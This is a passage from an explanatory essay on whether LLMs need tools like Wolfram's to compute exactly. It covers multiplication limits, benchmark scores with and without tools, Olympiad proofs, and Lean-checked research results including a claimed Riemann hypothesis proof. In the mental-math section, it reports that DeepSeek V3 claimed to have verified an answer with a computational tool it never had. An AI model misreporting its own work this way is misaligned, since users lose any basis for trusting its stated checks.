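plus whatever carries over from the columns to its right, where a₀ is the units digit of the first number, a₁ its tens digit and so on. The model has to combine digits from all over the text to produce one token. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) concludes that standard training does not encourage a transformer to learn these long-range connections. Its evidence comes from taking apart a network that had learned them through a different method, called implicit chain of thought, in which the training examples start with written steps and gradually lose them. This is a small, concrete case of Wolfram's tradeoff between capability and trainability: suitable weights exist, but ordinary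 training doesn't find them. In this case, though, researchers got around it by changing the training, without adding a calculator.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication involves long-range dependencies only because models write numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating the same local operation. Such a network, however, is closer to the small built-in computer that Wolfram had imagined than to an LLM.

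Larger models can do much more without written reasoning, but progress has been fairly slow. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended Ryan Greenblatt's earlier measurements to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 sets of questions on mathematics, coding and other subjects, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs for a question, and used the curve to find the human time at which the model's success rate is 50%.

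GPT-5.5 had even odds of directly answering questions that take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. An LLM estimated some of the human times. The researchers also measured difficulty by counting the tokens that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 had even odds of directly answering questions on which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

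The theoretical limit on a single pass therefore leaves much room for improvement in practice. These results don't isolate the effect of size, since newer models also differ in their data and training. In Bolton and colleagues' test, the smaller of the two Qwen3.5 models was more accurate. Succeeding half the time is also far from the reliability Wolfram had in mind. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass.

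### Multiplication with written working

Written reasoning raised the number of digits that models could handle. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication. The reasoning model o1 did much better but struggled with numbers of more than nine digits. Deng saw this as a failure to generalize, because a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones.

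Another explanation is that the model has learned the method but doesn't always follow it. One user asked a chatbot to explain a multiplication algorithm and then carry it out. The chatbot skipped most of the steps and got the product wrong. When the user insisted on every step, it got the product right. People make the same kind of error when they estimate a long product instead of working it out.

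Newer models have passed Deng's nine-digit mark, at least in an informal test. sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, asked 67 models for seven products, five times each. The easiest was 12 × 12 and the hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved six of the seven. One of them, o3-mini, simplified a seven-digit product with a trick familiar from mental arithmetic:

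1,234,567 × 8,901,234 = 1,234,567 × (9,000,000 − 98,766)

DeepSeek V3 claimed to have checked its work with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

The improvement on the hardest product is uncertain because the original answer key was wrong. The exact answer is 121,932,631,112,635,269, but the program rounded it because JavaScript's ordinary numbers can't represent every integer of that size. The 2025 test would therefore have marked a correct answer wrong. sanand0 also doesn't specify whether the 2026 models could run code. Even if they couldn't, 35 correct answers out of 35 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, and the digits of the hardest pair run in order, so its product may well appear in training text. Still,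 the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that LLMs can't multiply exactly.

### When a calculator helps

The most direct way to measure a tool's value is to run the same model on the same problems with and without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Call or Not to Call* with six open models and GPT-5.5. Each model answered once with no tool, once with a tool it had to use, and once with a tool it could choose whether to use. Three of the six tasks involved a calculator: 1,319 word problems with large numbers, 1,000 products of two to seven factors, and the squares of 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits.

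Tools helped mainly on problems that a model got wrong by itself, and the models often misjudged which problems those were. For the open models, a small classifier that read the network's internal state generally predicted the need for a tool better than the model's own report did. Calling a tool could also make an answer worse. On a separate web search task, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did worse with search on 32% of the questions it had answered well without it. A calculator doesn't return misleading web pages, but the model still has to work out which calculation to request and write it in a valid form, and GPT-4 often failed to do this in 2023.

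The calculator tasks are a fair test of models that have to answer briefly, but not of what models can do with unlimited written reasoning. Wu and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens. The numbers to be squared had 22 digits on average. Squaring a 22-digit number by long multiplication takes 484 single-digit products before any addition, and squaring a 40-digit number takes 1,600. At one token per product, the longest calculations could not fit within the cap. To use a calculator, a model has to write only the number and an instruction to square it, so when tokens are limited, a calculator helps even a model that knows the method perfectly.

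## Mathematical results without tools, and the tools that systems use

A hard proof may need very little arithmetic, so a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication could still be good at mathematics. Wolfram's claim about mathematics therefore needs evidence beyond arithmetic tests. The clearest evidence comes from a contest in which human entrants also work without calculators.

### The 2025 Olympiad

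The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal, and relied heavily on symbolic tools. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some solutions took up to three days.

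A year later, an experimental OpenAI reasoning model attempted the 2025 problems within the students' time limits. Alexander Wei, who announced the result for OpenAI, said the model had no tools or internet access, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The IMO did not grade the proofs, and OpenAI describes the result as "gold medal-level performance".

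Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35, and the contest's coordinators graded its work. Google reported that the system worked in ordinary language throughout and within the time limit, so it did not rely on Lean as AlphaProof had. Google was less explicit than OpenAI about whether its system used other tools.

The first problem shows what such a proof involves. It concerns all points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, where n is at least 3. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. Together, n different lines must cover every point. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to determine how many of the lines can be sunny.

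The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its boundary, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. So one line must run along a side, and that line isn't sunny. Removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating the argument reduces the problem to n = 3, where checking a few cases gives 0, 1 or 3 as the answer.

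Neither model solved the sixth problem, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of a 2,025 × 2,025 grid. Still, the five solutions are hard to reconcile with Wolfram's expectation in 2023 that ChatGPT would fail at sophisticated formal logic, if that expectation extends to later LLMs.

### Scores with and without tools

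AI companies sometimes test the same model with and without tools. Two common tests are the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The scores below come from OpenAI's and Google's launch announcements. With tools, the models could run code on both tests and also search the web on Humanity's Last Exam.

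| Model | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2025, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 88.9% | 98.4% | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 94.6% | 99.6% | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 95.0% | 100% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 100% | Not reported | 34.5% | 45.5% |

On AIME, the gap shrank from 9.5 points to about 5, and GPT-5.2 had a perfect score that a tool could not have improved. The 2025 questions had been public since February 2025, so the later models may have seen them in training.

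A tool can also change what an AIME problem tests. One 2025 problem is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. The second equals 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, with a sum of 70. A model with Python can try the first thousand bases and add up the ones that work. The higher score with Python therefore partly reflects an easier task.

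On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between scores with and without tools grew from 4.6 points for o3 to 11 for GPT-5.2. The tools included web search, so some of the gain probably came from looking up facts rather than exact calculation. Scores have risen a great deal since then. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, but that score alone does not show how much the tools contributed.

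### Open problems

Research results from 2026 are more impressive than contest scores but less clear as evidence about tools. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the papers fall into 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

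OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It did not say in the announcement whether the model could run code or search the web while it worked. An "agent" usually has some tools, so it would be unsafe to count these results as tool-free.

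OpenAI did disclose the use of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote on the Xena Project blog in November that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. But a system can use Lean either to find a proof or to check one it already has, and only the first use supports Wolfram's claim that an LLM needs a tool to work out the mathematics.

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's August release of ten results, describes how a model found the solutions, using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's Sol model. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and finally the model translated the arguments into Lean. By contrast, The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by George Tsoukalas and colleagues that used Lean during the search. An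 LLM proposed proof strategies and Lean checked each step. The agent solved nine open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Besides programs, other models and people can check a model's work. For First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians put to AI systems, OpenAI had its model exchange drafts with ChatGPT for verification. People also suggested strategies to retry, passed on expert feedback and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts.

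A successful Lean check also does not always show that the argument a model wrote in English is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. In that paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof. A model can repair or replace a faulty step while translating its own argument into Lean, so Lean can verify the theorem even when the original reasoning was flawed.

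### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s with real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to other values of s. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If it is true, the count of primes below a given number differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly that number's square root, apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628.

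*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge says he proposed combining two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to a suitable analogy, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested that a construction called a chain of theta lifts should have length √X for a sum of length X over the primes.

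In the quoted passages, Alpöge credits Claude with helping to formalize the arguments but does not say what other software Claude could use. Writing 17 million lines of working Lean would be very hard without running Lean repeatedly. It is unclear whether Lean's error messages also helped Claude find the argument, so the proof cannot count as tool-free.

Human expertise also contributed to the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise contrasts the proof with other recent AI results, which seem to have needed less expertise from the person in charge. This is a fair objection to the claim that Claude solved the problem by itself, but it gives little support to Wolfram's remedy, because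 Alpöge contributed mathematical direction rather than exact calculation.

Checking the proof required a symbolic tool. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released only the Lean code. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline read as if "an insane person" had written it and that the formalization was the only reason to take it seriously.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The communities confirmed that the code compiles and that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the real Riemann hypothesis. They then used two independent programs to compare that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code, in case a changed definition had made the theorem easier. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages checked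 the raw proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. An LLM checking the 17 million lines one by one would have to make fewer than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting them all right.

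Claude had produced a smaller result on the zeta function in August. Anthropic describes it as an unintended byproduct of a request about the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude could not resolve at the time. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. Anthropic's annotated record of the run notes that the agent did its visible thinking in files and that other copies of Claude acted as referees. Keeping notes in a file is closer to using pencil and paper than a calculator. The record is unusually detailed, but it leaves out the model's private reasoning.

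### When the mathematics is a search

People find the answers to some problems through heavy computation. For example, they use it to search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is (3, 5), and the tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many more. The rank is the number of independent starting points a curve has for this process, which is 1 for this curve.

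Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. In a typical search, a computer generates a huge number of candidate curves, discards most of them using quick tests with remainders, and searches the rest for solutions. Writing out those calculations as tokens would take an impractical amount of computation. Checking a find is comparatively easy, because a program only has to confirm that the 32 points lie on the curve and are independent. The symbolic tool is essential to the discovery here, whereas its known role in the work on the Riemann hypothesis was in checking.

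AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also depends on running code. Its LLM writes programs to construct a mathematical object, and a computer runs and scores them so that the LLM can improve the best ones. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. These cases support Wolfram's view that LLMs benefit from exact computation, but neither search required his products.

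### The tools that deployed systems call

AI companies most often build in Python for calculation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let developers have a model write and run Python code. Python can do much of what Wolfram demonstrated in January 2023. It computes 3⁷³ exactly from the expression `3**73`. With SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics, `integrate(x**2*cos(2*x), x)` gives the integral that ChatGPT got wrong. SciPy, another free library, gives the circumference of the ellipse in one line. However, Python has no built-in figures for Turkish livestock, and a model that searches the web for them may find a bad source. Wolfram's curated data could have an advantage there.

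In February 2026, Wolfram's company launched the Foundation Tool, which gives LLMs access to Wolfram Language and Wolfram|Alpha. It uses "computation-augmented generation", which adds newly computed results to the model's text, whereas the more familiar retrieval-augmented generation adds passages found in existing documents. Developers can connect it to an existing system, build its components into their own product, or use Wolfram's combined package of an LLM and the tool.

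The first option uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting LLMs to outside programs, so unlike the 2023 plugin, it doesn't depend on one company's plugin store. Wolfram Research lists Claude Desktop, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor as compatible programs. It also argues that customers can save money by pairing the tool with a cheaper LLM, and that they can inspect the code behind each answer, although they can inspect Python code as well.

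The Foundation Tool's compatibility does not show that it is used, and the company's product page has no user numbers or paired test scores. There seems to be no independent test of the tool comparable to the 105-problem test of the old plugin, so its benefit over Python for a current model is unknown.

### Wolfram's position in 2026

Wolfram announced the product in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. Looking back to 2023, he recalls wondering whether LLMs would need tools at all, or might "somehow magically find a way to do deep computation themselves". He says they have not. He calls LLMs impressive, useful and in many ways human-like, but "not precise", and writes that what they do is not "about deep computation". He expects most of the growth in their practical value to come from how people harness and connect them.

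The essay gives no error rates or new examples and does not mention the Olympiad. Wolfram still has a strong case on long computations because of the cost. His point about precision depends on the standard used. He asks whether LLMs could "guarantee" precise, reliable results, which is a stricter standard than the reliability he discussed in January 2023. An LLM that chooses tokens by probability gives no such guarantee, even if it is nearly always right, while a proof checker comes much closer to giving one.

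Wolfram addressed research mathematics in September, before the October papers and the Riemann proof. In *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), he calls modern AI "unquestionably useful, sometimes very useful". He considers it most useful for drawing on the themes and ideas of the mathematical literature. At its best, he says, it also makes connections, because it has in effect read millions of papers while a person has read hundreds, and it can easily try many combinations.

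But he says the core of pure mathematics is "the human imagination that guides what questions to ...". He compares the current excitement to the launch of Mathematica in 1988, when some people thought software would make mathematics pointless. Mathematica took over symbolic integration, and mathematicians went on to harder things.

The 2023 claim applied no matter who chose the question, so this argument does not defend it, though it may be a good account of what makes mathematics valuable. OpenAI's Olympiad model had no tools and proved five hard theorems. Wolfram's claim set a lower bar than research, and problems that occupy gifted students for hours are hard enough to meet it, even if the people who set those problems already know that a short solution exists.

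On the choice of questions, most of the 2026 results fit Wolfram's description, since people had posed the problems. Claude's August result is a partial exception because nobody had asked for it. According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.
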